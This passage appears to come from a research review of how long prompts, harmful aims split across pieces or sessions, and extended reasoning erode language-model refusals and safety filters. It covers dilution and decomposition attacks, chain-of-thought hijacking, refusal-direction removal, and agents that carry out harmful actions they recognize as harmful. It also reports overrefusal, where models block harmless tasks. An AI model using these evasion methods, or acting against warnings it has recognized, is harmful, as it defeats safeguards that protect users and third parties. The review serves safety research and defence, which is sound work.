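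When neutral text surrounded the harmful passage, the filters caught 76% of harmful inputs at the shortest length but only 25% at the longest. When the passage was repeated instead, the rate fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the drop therefore came from the harmful text being a small share of the input. Length itself had a smaller effect, which Chen and colleagues attribute to things such as limits on the filters' context windows.

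Inside six of the filters, the neutral text drew attention away from the harmful passage as it grew, and the filter's tendency to choose the label "unsafe" weakened at the same time. Showing the filter only the harmful passage raised detection from 48% to 70%, while showing it an equal amount of neutral text instead lowered detection to 24%. Shortening the input therefore improved detection only when the harmful passage was kept.

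Splitting a long input into chunks and checking each one improved detection without further training. Chunking helps only if at least one chunk is recognizably harmful, so it would do little against requests like those Fu and colleagues study, whose aim is spread over many harmless-looking pieces.

These filters classify text and don't answer requests, so dilution may affect a chat model differently. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) proposes that refusal signals weaken in a similar way when a model reasons at length before answering. The filter results still matter for whole systems, because a developer may rely on a filter to catch what the model fails to refuse. Length also affected some filters much more than others. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B still caught 69% of harmful inputs at the longest length, down from 84%, while WildGuard 7B fell from 86% to almost none.

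### Safety training with long texts

If models refuse less often in long prompts because they learned to refuse in short ones, training on longer examples should help. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in a separate work also titled *LongSafety*, built a training set of 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Some examples contained a harmful question and harmless text, while others contained long text that was partly or entirely harmful. They used the set to train six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

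LongSafetyBench measures the effect with about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on long texts. The options distinguish a model that misunderstands the task, one that misses the harmful information, one that notices the harm but responds unsafely, and one that notices it and responds safely. The benchmark can thus separate recognizing harm from refusing, which attack success rate does not. But picking the safe option from a list is easier than writing a safe answer, so a model that picks correctly may still write an unsafe answer.

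Training on the long examples improved the models' safety scores without lowering their general ability. Safety also improved on types of task left out of the training and on texts longer than those used in it. In the most informative comparison, Huang, Liu and colleagues kept the same questions and answers but removed the long texts, then combined these shortened examples with ordinary, harmless training on long texts. Safety in long prompts improved less than with the full examples.

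A model can therefore learn to handle long texts and to refuse harmful requests in short ones, but still be less safe when it has to do both. This is a case of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described. The evidence also suggests that developers can close much of the gap by including long texts in safety training, although it comes from small models and a multiple-choice test.

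### Agents and long conversations

An agent's context fills up with its own earlier work, tool results and messages, so its prompt may be long even when nobody is attacking it. *When Refusals Fail* tested four models on harmful and harmless tasks, with up to 200,000 added tokens that were either text or random. As more random tokens were added, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, while GPT-5's stayed high.

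Both changes are hard to interpret because the models also became worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's score on these fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. A model that has stopped functioning may no longer refuse, but it can't carry out the harmful task either. Some of GPT-4.1 nano's additional refusals may have had nothing to do with safety training. The main lesson is that both models failed well within their advertised context windows of one and two million tokens.

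More recent models still have trouble with long histories, but the trouble is subtler. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent follows a safety constraint it received earlier. When the history was long and the constraint was stated explicitly, GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of tasks safely, the highest rate of any model tested. When it had to recover the constraint from the history, that rate fell by 12.4 percentage points, and unsafe completions rose by 11.4 points.

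Having to recall a constraint could cause problems even in a short history, so the study also measured that. If $S$ is the share of tasks that an agent completes safely, the additional effect of a long history is

$$(S_{\text{long, recalled}}-S_{\text{long, stated}})-(S_{\text{short, recalled}}-S_{\text{short, stated}}).$$

A negative value means that having to recall the constraint reduces safety more in a long history than in a short one. Overall, longer histories made it harder for agents to find and apply earlier constraints. No one was trying to jailbreak these agents, so the results show a weakness an attacker might exploit but don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

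In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the prompt. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation. The share stayed low later on, even when the simulated user's messages looked less harmful. One possible explanation is that the model's earlier concessions remain in the context and make further concessions more likely, much as invented examples do in a many-shot attack. But a harmless-looking message can still serve a harmful aim, and the study does not claim that accumulated context is the only cause.

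In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in ordinary use. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, the company said that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade in long ones. OpenAI has since developed safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, and the company says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

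The strongest models seem most likely to keep refusing once they have refused. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) follows agents through long tasks and records when an agent at first stays within its safety limits but later does something unsafe. This was uncommon in the strongest models and much more common in weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 4% of the unsafe tasks, but it also refused 17% of harmless requests and completed 72% of the harmless tasks. Part of its safety may therefore come from refusing more readily, so the result doesn't show that greater capability makes refusals last longer.

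## Whether models refuse harmful aims they have to infer

When an attacker spreads a harmful aim across several pieces of text, a model must find the pieces, combine them, and recognize that the result is harmful before it can refuse. A model that handles long texts well is better at finding and combining the pieces, but the attack also relies on the model doing both. A more capable model is therefore safer only if it reliably recognizes the harm and refuses.

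### Stated and inferred aims

Fu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They prepared four versions of each of 100 AdvBench requests. One version states the request outright. The others divide it into two pieces that complement each other, three that form a sequence, or four whose connection the model has to deduce. Every prompt ends with the same neutral question. The request or its pieces appear either alone or inside 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of unrelated text from books. The table shows the safety ratio, the share of responses that don't count as a successful jailbreak, averaged over 15 models.

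| Harmful aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two pieces | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three pieces | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four pieces, connection unstated | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Having to infer the aim reduced safety far more than length did. In the hardest version, safety was 48 points lower than for stated requests with no added text, and the longest text lowered it by only 12 more. Three of the models gave similar results on all 520 AdvBench requests. On 100 HarmBench requests, OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B did better, but at 64,000 tokens they were still safe on only 51% to 71% of inferred requests, compared with 91% to 92% of stated ones.

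The safety ratio counts every response as safe unless the judge gives it the top score of 5, so it isn't a refusal rate. A response that scores 4 can still contain plainly prohibited material. In one published example, GPT-OSS 20B wrote a step-by-step account of a software attack with a reminder to use it responsibly, and this counted as safe because the judge gave it a 4. Confused or incomplete answers also count as safe, which may be why Qwen3-Next 80B seemed to become safer as the text got longer, with its ratio rising from 29% to 64% in the hardest version.

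Another weakness of the comparison between stated and inferred aims is that the pieces can include technical details that the original request lacks. A model given the pieces may only have to organize harmful material already in the prompt, whereas a model given the plain request has to supply it. Some of the gap may therefore arise because models are more willing to summarize harmful material than to produce it. An attacker who already has the details also gains less from the answer.

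Not all the aims were fully hidden. An independent check found that no single piece contained the whole request, but 161 of the 300 sets included at least one piece with some sign of harm. A model could refuse those prompts without working out the full aim, so safe responses don't always show that the model inferred it.

### Finding, combining and refusing

To check whether models could find and combine the pieces, Fu and colleagues also divided up harmless aims. GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed these 95% to 100% of the time at every length. With harmful aims at 64,000 tokens, the safety ratio was only 37% to 44% for GPT-OSS 120B and 2% to 14% for Gemini 3 Flash. Fu and colleagues conclude that difficulty reconstructing the aim doesn't cause the failures.

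The control is more informative about the safe responses than the unsafe ones, since a model can hardly fulfil a scattered request without combining the pieces. With no added text, GPT-OSS 120B was safe on 90% to 93% of the inferred aims and reconstructed all the harmless ones, so its safe responses probably didn't just reflect confusion. However, the control covered only three models and left out GPT-5.2 and the Claude models, which had some of the highest safety ratios.

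GPT-OSS 120B was about equally safe whether the pieces were near the start, in the middle or near the end of the text, even though models often have trouble finding information in the middle of a long text. The distance between pieces mattered more. The model's average safety ratio was 86% when the pieces were next to each other and 68% when they were spread throughout the text. Spreading them over only a quarter of the text had the same effect as spreading them over all of it. GPT-OSS 20B scored 72% to 74% in every arrangement, so keeping pieces together may not make every model safer.

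Related text made models safer than unrelated text, by 11 points at 4,000 tokens and 32 points at 64,000. Shah et al. and Lu et al. found the opposite for requests stated outright. Both results could hold if text on the same subject makes a stated request look ordinary but makes the purpose of scattered pieces clearer. The related text in this experiment also covered law and regulation, which may have alerted the models.

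### Similar ability, different results

The next table compares nine of the models on the hardest version. The ratings come from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, and cover answers to longer queries.

| Model | Rating on longer queries | Safe, no added text | Safe, 16,000 tokens | Safe, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1423 | 17% | 17% | 13% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1430 | 51% | 43% | 44% |
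| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1432 | 74% | 60% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1439 | 29% | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1443 | 68% | 40% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 92% | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1468 | 18% | 11% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1479 | 84% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1490 | 28% | 10% | 11% |

The ratings of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 are only 26 points apart, so people would prefer GPT-5.2's answer about 54% of the time. Yet at 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 78% of the harmful aims it had to infer, and GPT-4.1 to 13%. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest rating of all 15 models and one of the lowest safety ratios.

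Across the 15 models, this rating has a correlation of −0.17 with average safety on inferred aims at 64,000 tokens. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.63 to 0.37, so capability could have a moderate effect in either direction. The large safety differences between similarly rated models fit the view that safety training matters more than capability. But the models also differ in age and in how much they reason before answering, and GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning stage.

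In long prompts, the more capable model in a family may be less safe. With no added text, GPT-OSS 120B was safer than the 20B model on the full set of AdvBench requests (91% vs. 86%, averaged over the three ways of dividing the request), but at 64,000 tokens it was less safe (46% vs. 51%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 showed the same reversal on the 100 requests. A larger model might be better at reconnecting distant pieces of a request but no better at refusing the result. On HarmBench, however, the larger GPT-OSS model was safer at 64,000 tokens, so the pattern depends on the requests.

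### More reasoning effort

GPT-OSS 120B has low, medium and high reasoning effort settings, so Fu and colleagues could change how much it reasoned without retraining it. With no added text, its safety ratio on inferred aims was 72% at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. At 64,000 tokens, the figures were 12%, 40% and 63%. The model could therefore recognize and refuse many of the aims it normally helped with. But even at high effort, it was less safe at 64,000 tokens than at low effort with no added text.

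Later gains in safety took more reasoning. Moving from low to medium effort raised the safety ratio by 38 points. Moving from medium to high added another 16, while average reasoning length grew from 220 to 599 tokens. Extra effort helped most on the aims that were hardest to infer. At low effort, the model was safe on 31% of the two-piece aims and 21% of the four-piece ones, but at high effort it reached about 80% on both.

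In published examples of GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning at low effort, the model identified the procedure and went straight to planning an answer. At high effort, it often began the same way and only later checked whether its policy allowed the answer. This suggests that effort matters because a model that stops reasoning early may never check its policy. The examples all concern one request, so they are weak evidence for this explanation.

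### Recognizing harm without acting on it

A model can infer an aim without recognizing that it is harmful. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) separated the two abilities in agents that carry out office tasks on a computer. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the water temperature as 40 °C, and another says that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Nobody is attempting a jailbreak, but the agent has to make the same kind of inference because neither page is alarming alone.

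The benchmark has 600 such scenarios, each paired with a harmless version that differs in one fact. General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot carried out the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1–22.0%. The models had opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of runs, so they rarely failed for lack of information.

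Zhou and colleagues then showed some of the models the same pages and asked whether to go ahead. With reasoning switched on, the models advised stopping in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the matching harmless ones. Yet when acting as agents, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions, including many they advised against when asked: they advised stopping in 81% to 89% of the cases where they had acted. The question may have made the models more likely to notice a problem, but their reasoning during the tasks also suggests that they recognized it. One DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning and then confirmed the booking in more than 80% of its harmful runs.

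Studies of other kinds of models also find a gap between recognizing harmful intent and refusing. According to *V-DEAL* (2026), six models that process video at least partly identified the harmful intent in 90% of responses. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests assistants that see through the user's camera, reports that models refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they understood, about twice the rate for those they didn't understand.

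The gap also varies by subject. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), open-weight models identified a harm as wrong but still gave guidance in 4% of cases about trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance. This variation is easier to explain by what safety training covers than by a general ability to recognize harm, although some surveillance requests may have seemed legitimate.

### Aims spread over separate tasks

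An attacker can also divide the work so that the model never sees all the pieces together. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested nine coding agents on 199 sequences of three routine programming tasks that together introduce a security flaw. Depending on the agent, 53% to 86% of the sequences ended in a flaw that a test program could exploit, and the agents refused only twice. Four of the agents were also asked directly for the same flaws, and they produced them in at most 20.4% of cases.

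The agents normally began each task without any memory of the earlier ones. Letting them remember all three tasks should have made the aim easier to infer, but it helped only a little. Steinberg and Gal's figures for the four agents tested both ways imply that it closed between 4% (GPT-5.4) and about 35% (GPT-5.3) of the gap between the divided and direct requests, although the paper says about half. Missing information therefore explains only part of the failure.

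Even a model that reliably refuses harmful aims it infers can be exploited if the pieces of a request arrive in separate conversations. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, split 600 harmful aims into harmless-looking questions and varied only the model that answered them. Another model combined the answers, and a panel of judge models compared the results. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to give answers more useful for the harmful aim. They also refused somewhat more often, but outright refusals rose only from 1.9% of answers for the smallest Gemma model to 5.4% for the largest.

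Liao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let $R$ be the chance that a model's combined answers form something forbidden, and $R^*$ the same chance if the answers followed the patterns in its training data exactly. For $k$ questions, they prove that

$$|R-R^*|\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i},$$

where $\Delta_i$ measures how far the model's answers to question $i$ differ from those patterns. A better language model has a smaller $\Delta_i$, so if the training data already supports a harmful combination, the model's risk should move closer to that level.

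The bound is of little use for answers of realistic length, because $\Delta_i$ adds up the model's excess error over the whole answer. If that error were only 0.01 per token, five answers of 200 tokens each would give a limit of about 2.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The comparison of real models is better evidence that capability makes this attack more useful.

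### When the aim is ambiguous

The same collection of facts can serve a student, a security team or a criminal. A model that refuses whenever a harmful use is conceivable would block many people who only want to summarize documents. Human judgement may not help much either. Five people reviewed the 21 least conspicuous task sequences in Steinberg and Gal's benchmark, and they saw nothing suspicious in at least 80% of their verdicts.

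Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 between the two across 32 models. Fu and colleagues measured the trade-off directly by adding a system instruction to consider the harm the combined information could do. They also tested 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Model | Safe on inferred aims, before | Safe on inferred aims, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after |
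|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 68% | 97% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 2.3% | 13.3% |

The instruction worked very well, which is further evidence that the models could already recognize many of these aims. It also made models refuse harmless requests, to varying degrees. For GPT-5.2, if harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the instruction would block one more harmless request for every two harmful answers it prevented. Harmless requests are far more common in ordinary use, so it could block many more of them for each harmful answer prevented. The test counted only complete refusals, so it would miss answers that became vague or overcautious.

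The harmless twins in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark test the objection better, because they require combining the same facts as the harmful tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the harmful action, but it stopped without finishing 20.9% of the harmless tasks. For Claude Opus 5, that figure was 24% to 33%, depending on its settings. GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort stopped unnecessarily in only 5.6% of runs and carried out the harmful action in 3.6%. A model can therefore be fairly safe without stopping at every possible danger, though GPT-6.1 Sol still failed to complete about one harmless task in six.

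In that benchmark, an instruction to look for anything unsafe on the screen also caused only a small drop in completion of harmless tasks. With reasoning on, the drop was 2.7 points for one DeepSeek model, while its rate of harmful actions fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. That rate was only 2.1% when the user described the danger, so the general warning was much less effective than a specific one.

Other defences use a separate filter to judge the aim. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains a filter to identify the user's intent before it assigns a category of risk and decides whether the request is safe. Identifying intent first is meant to make the filter less likely to block harmless questions on sensitive subjects or miss concealed intent. For attacks spread over several conversations, Liao and colleagues trained a small model to retrieve earlier questions that may serve the same hidden aim, so that a filter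 can judge them together. It retrieved related questions better than much larger general-purpose models. To use it, a provider would have to link a user's separate conversations, and an attacker could respond by using several accounts.

In programming, a reviewer can check for a harmful result without guessing anyone's intent. Steinberg and Gal asked a small open model to review the finished code as a security tester would. It caught 88.4% of the flawed changes and wrongly flagged 4.6% of 608 real ones, although the attacks had not been adapted to this kind of review. A model can also ask about the user's purpose before continuing. That works well in a case like the spa booking, where the user wants to avoid the harm, but someone attempting a jailbreak can lie.

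## Whether more reasoning before answering helps

Reasoning models can generate tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer. This adds to their inference-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while responding rather than during training. Developers and users can change the amount without retraining the model, usually through an effort setting or a limit on reasoning length.

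More reasoning could make a model safer by giving it time to work out what a disguised request is for and whether its safety training allows an answer. But the reasoning also becomes part of the text the model works from. If most of that text concerns something harmless, the harmful part of the prompt may have less influence by the time the answer begins, as can happen in a long document. Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning effort helped a model refuse requests whose harmful aims it had to infer, while reasoning had mixed effects in Su and colleagues' distraction test.

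### Attacks that faded with more reasoning

The best-known evidence that more reasoning helps comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of inference-time compute, without training them to resist the attacks.

Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the attacker planted instructions on a web page to try to make the model output a particular word. The attacks included many-shot prompts and prompts written by an automated attacker that learned from up to 25 failed attempts.

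In most of these tests, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although stronger attacks took more reasoning to resist. A few success rates rose before they fell, apparently because the model couldn't do the extra multiplication by seven that the attacker wanted when it reasoned very little.

These tasks resemble prompt injection more than jailbreaking, and the results for harmful requests were mixed. When the researchers combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks, the models' worst responses became safer with more reasoning. But an automated attacker that could reword the requests freely needed only a few attempts to succeed, no matter how much compute the models used.

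Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of harmful intent, and answering the reworded question might not break OpenAI's policies, even if the judge counted the answer as help with the original request. That may be right, but an attacker would also remove those signs to disguise a harmful request. The test can't show whether the models missed a harmful aim or were given a question they had no reason to refuse.

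Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of compute, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

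If every attempt had the same chance of success, the averages would imply a chance of about 9% at the lowest reasoning level and 4% at the highest. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences between the middle three levels mean little. More reasoning seems to have roughly halved the chance that an attempt would succeed, a much smaller effect than in the maths tasks.

Longer reasoning also didn't help in every case. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in those with a typical amount. The model often seemed stuck in unproductive loops. Difficult prompts could have caused both the long reasoning and the successful attacks, so this doesn't prove that the longer reasoning made the attacks succeed.

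### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, setting reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ 32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the shortest limit and 75% at the longest. It also resisted more attempts to extract a secret, up from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3 8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

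The prompts in the first two tests stated what the model should ignore or protect, and Wu, Xiang and colleagues credit the gains to those statements. Reasoning gave the model more chance to apply a rule stated in the prompt, but for a harmful request the model usually has to rely on what it learned in safety training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra compute helps more when the model is already robust and when the attack resembles its training data. If so, reasoning can add to good safety training but is a poor substitute for it.

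A model can also write something harmful in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning grew longer. Some decline is to be expected, because longer text has more places for harmful content to appear. If each token has a 0.01% chance of introducing harmful content, the chance that any appears is about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000, by the same arithmetic as for repeated jailbreak attempts. Harmful reasoning matters most in open models, because anyone running one can read its reasoning, whereas the leading companies usually hide theirs.

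### Reasoning about a disguised request

The harmful requests in that study were mostly undisguised. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of plain and disguised AdvBench requests with reasoning switched off and on. Of the three disguises, FlipAttack and ArtPrompt encode the request so that the model has to decode it, and PAP uses persuasive language.

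| Request | Qwen3 8B refusals, reasoning off | Qwen3 8B refusals, reasoning on | GLM 4.6 refusals, reasoning off | GLM 4.6 refusals, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| FlipAttack | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| ArtPrompt | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% |
| PAP | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |

Reasoning barely changed how often models refused plain requests, but it lowered refusals for every disguise. Wu, Xiong and colleagues attribute this to attention dilution, in which the growing reasoning competes with the original prompt for the model's attention. Reasoning may also have helped models decode the disguised requests, especially with FlipAttack, where refusals fell furthest. If the judge counted some confused responses as refusals, reasoning could have turned them into answers without making models less likely to refuse requests they understood.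 A test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues also suggested that reasoning lets a model follow harder disguises.

The study's other evidence for what the researchers call "alignment collapse" comes from maths problems. When they wrapped the problems in distracting scenarios, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 20.8% to 14.2% without reasoning, and from 31.7% to 19.2% with the longest reasoning. The loss was larger with reasoning, but "collapse" is too strong a word because the model still solved more of the distracting problems with reasoning than without it.

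### How researchers read refusal inside a model

Counting refusals doesn't show what happens to a model's tendency to refuse while it is still reasoning. To follow that, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations in 13 open chat models as they processed harmful and harmless instructions. At a given layer and position, the difference between the two averages is

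$$\mathbf r=\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They tried this at many layers and positions and kept the difference that best controlled refusal, which they call the refusal direction. The strength of the signal in any activation $\mathbf h$ is its component along that direction:

$$R=\frac{\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf r}{\lVert\mathbf r\rVert}.$$

If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 6) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the refusal direction would be (3, 4), which has length 5. The component along this direction would be 7.2 for the harmful average and 2.2 for the harmless one. An activation of (2, 3) would have a component of 3.6, much closer to that of the harmless average. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

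To test whether the direction causes refusal or only accompanies it, Arditi and colleagues removed its component throughout each model. The models then answered many harmful requests they had refused before. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests, including a question about the benefits of yoga.

A single direction may not fully capture refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusals for safety and refusals of tasks the model can't do, although steering along any of them has similar effects.

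### Long reasoning about something else

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* uses the refusal direction to study models that reason at length about harmless, unrelated tasks before they address a harmful request. On 100 HarmBench requests, the attack success rate was 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100% for Grok 3 Mini, and 94% for both o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. An automated attacker revised the prompts after each failure, so the length of the reasoning alone does not explain these rates.

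A pilot test varied the length of reasoning more directly. The open model s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to almost nothing, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The last condition changed the prompt as well as the length of reasoning.

The internal measurements came mainly from Qwen3 14B. Removing the refusal direction raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 94% to 1%, so the signal clearly affects refusal in this reasoning model too. The researchers then kept the prompt the same and stopped the harmless reasoning at six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the refusal signal weakened for harmful requests, particularly in the later layers, but stayed much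 the same for harmless ones.

They also measured attention, which is how a model draws information from earlier tokens. As the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the model gave less attention to the harmful words relative to the harmless part of the prompt.

To test for a causal link, the researchers picked the 60 heads in which this decline was strongest. Disabling six of them weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads did, and those in earlier layers had a larger effect. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) similarly reports that removing a different set of heads reduced refusal more than removing random ones.

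These interventions show that the heads help maintain the refusal signal, but not that the jailbreak succeeds because of a loss of attention in those heads. A stronger test would restore attention to the harmful words during long reasoning and see whether the model refuses again. Wu, Xiong and colleagues report that a similar defence, which keeps re-emphasizing the original prompt as the model reasons, makes models more robust. But it emphasizes the whole prompt, so this result can't isolate the effect of attention to the harmful words.

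### A signal that lasts until the answer

A model's tendency to refuse can drop suddenly instead of fading gradually. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In reasoning models with weak safety training, the estimate rose and stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with stronger safety training showed little or no drop.

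The weak models had apparently detected the harm, but something overrode their refusal at the end of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues traced much of the drop in the refusal signal to a small set of attention heads that worked against refusal. Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common, so the reasoning contributed to the failure even though the signal lasted through most of it.

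Reasoning can also support a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The model then complied with 39% of the requests when its original reasoning stayed in place and 70% when they removed it. The original reasoning had evidently been helping the model refuse.

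When the model wrote new reasoning under the same intervention, it complied with 94% of requests. When the researchers switched off the intervention but kept the new reasoning, the model still complied with 48%. The content of the reasoning therefore made a large difference, at least in this small model.

### Do the results conflict?

In most of OpenAI's tests, the model reasoned about its assigned task, including which text to ignore, whereas in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* it reasoned about unrelated work. Both results could be right if reasoning helps when the model uses it to decide whether to answer and hurts when it distracts the model from that decision. Zaremba and colleagues saw signs of the second effect themselves when their automated attacker sometimes found distractions that made the model reason for unusually long.

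The two studies also disagree less than they first appear to. Neither found a clear benefit from more reasoning effort when an automated attacker could freely adapt harmful requests, although human attackers needed more attempts against o1-preview at the highest effort level. The hijacking attack on GPT-5 mini succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With 50 requests, the difference between minimal and high effort is only two requests.

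What a model reasons about is unlikely to explain everything. The models in Wu, Xiong and colleagues' study presumably reasoned about the disguised request, yet they refused less often. They may have reasoned mostly about how to decode the request and plan an answer, and little about whether they should give one.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving an open model the same harmful requests with different reasoning before the answer. The reasoning would be about whether to help in one version, how to carry out the request in another, and unrelated work in a third. Each version would come in several lengths, with the prompt and the last few tokens of reasoning unchanged. If refusals fell with length in all three versions, length itself would be the likely cause. If refusals rose with longer reasoning about whether to help but fell with longer unrelated work, the content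 would matter more. The researchers would also need to measure the quality of the answers, since a model that has lost track of the request may neither refuse nor help.

### Whether the decision comes before the reasoning

The visible reasoning may also often have little effect. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tried to predict whether four open models would refuse, using only their activations at the first token of reasoning. Given one prompt that a model later refused and one that it later answered, their classifier ranked the two correctly 84% to 95% of the time. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. Forcing the model to reason past its natural stopping point didn't change this.

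Switching reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of the prompts in any test. It made Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Phi-4 Reasoning more likely to answer both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS 20B became more likely to refuse both. None of the four models became consistently better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

An early prediction doesn't prove that later reasoning is useless, since an easy case may need no further thought. The result also may not hold for larger models, or for prompts whose harmful aim the model has to piece together. Fu and colleagues saw the largest gains from reasoning effort on prompts of that kind.

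### Current models and training to check intent

In tests of newer models, reasoning effort had a small effect on how often prompt injection succeeded. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacking model succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra on 19.4% of single attempts at low effort and 17.6% at high effort. Within ten attempts, the rates were 48.4% and 43.6%. For Claude Opus 4.8 working in a browser with its safeguards on, VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 0.5% with reasoning and zero without it. The 0.5% represents only about six successes in 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 test environments.

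Reasoning models seem to resist pressure better across several turns. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine and found that most did significantly better than ordinary instruction-tuned models, though misleading suggestions worked on all nine. The most common failures were self-doubt and social conformity, which differ from failing to notice a hidden aim.

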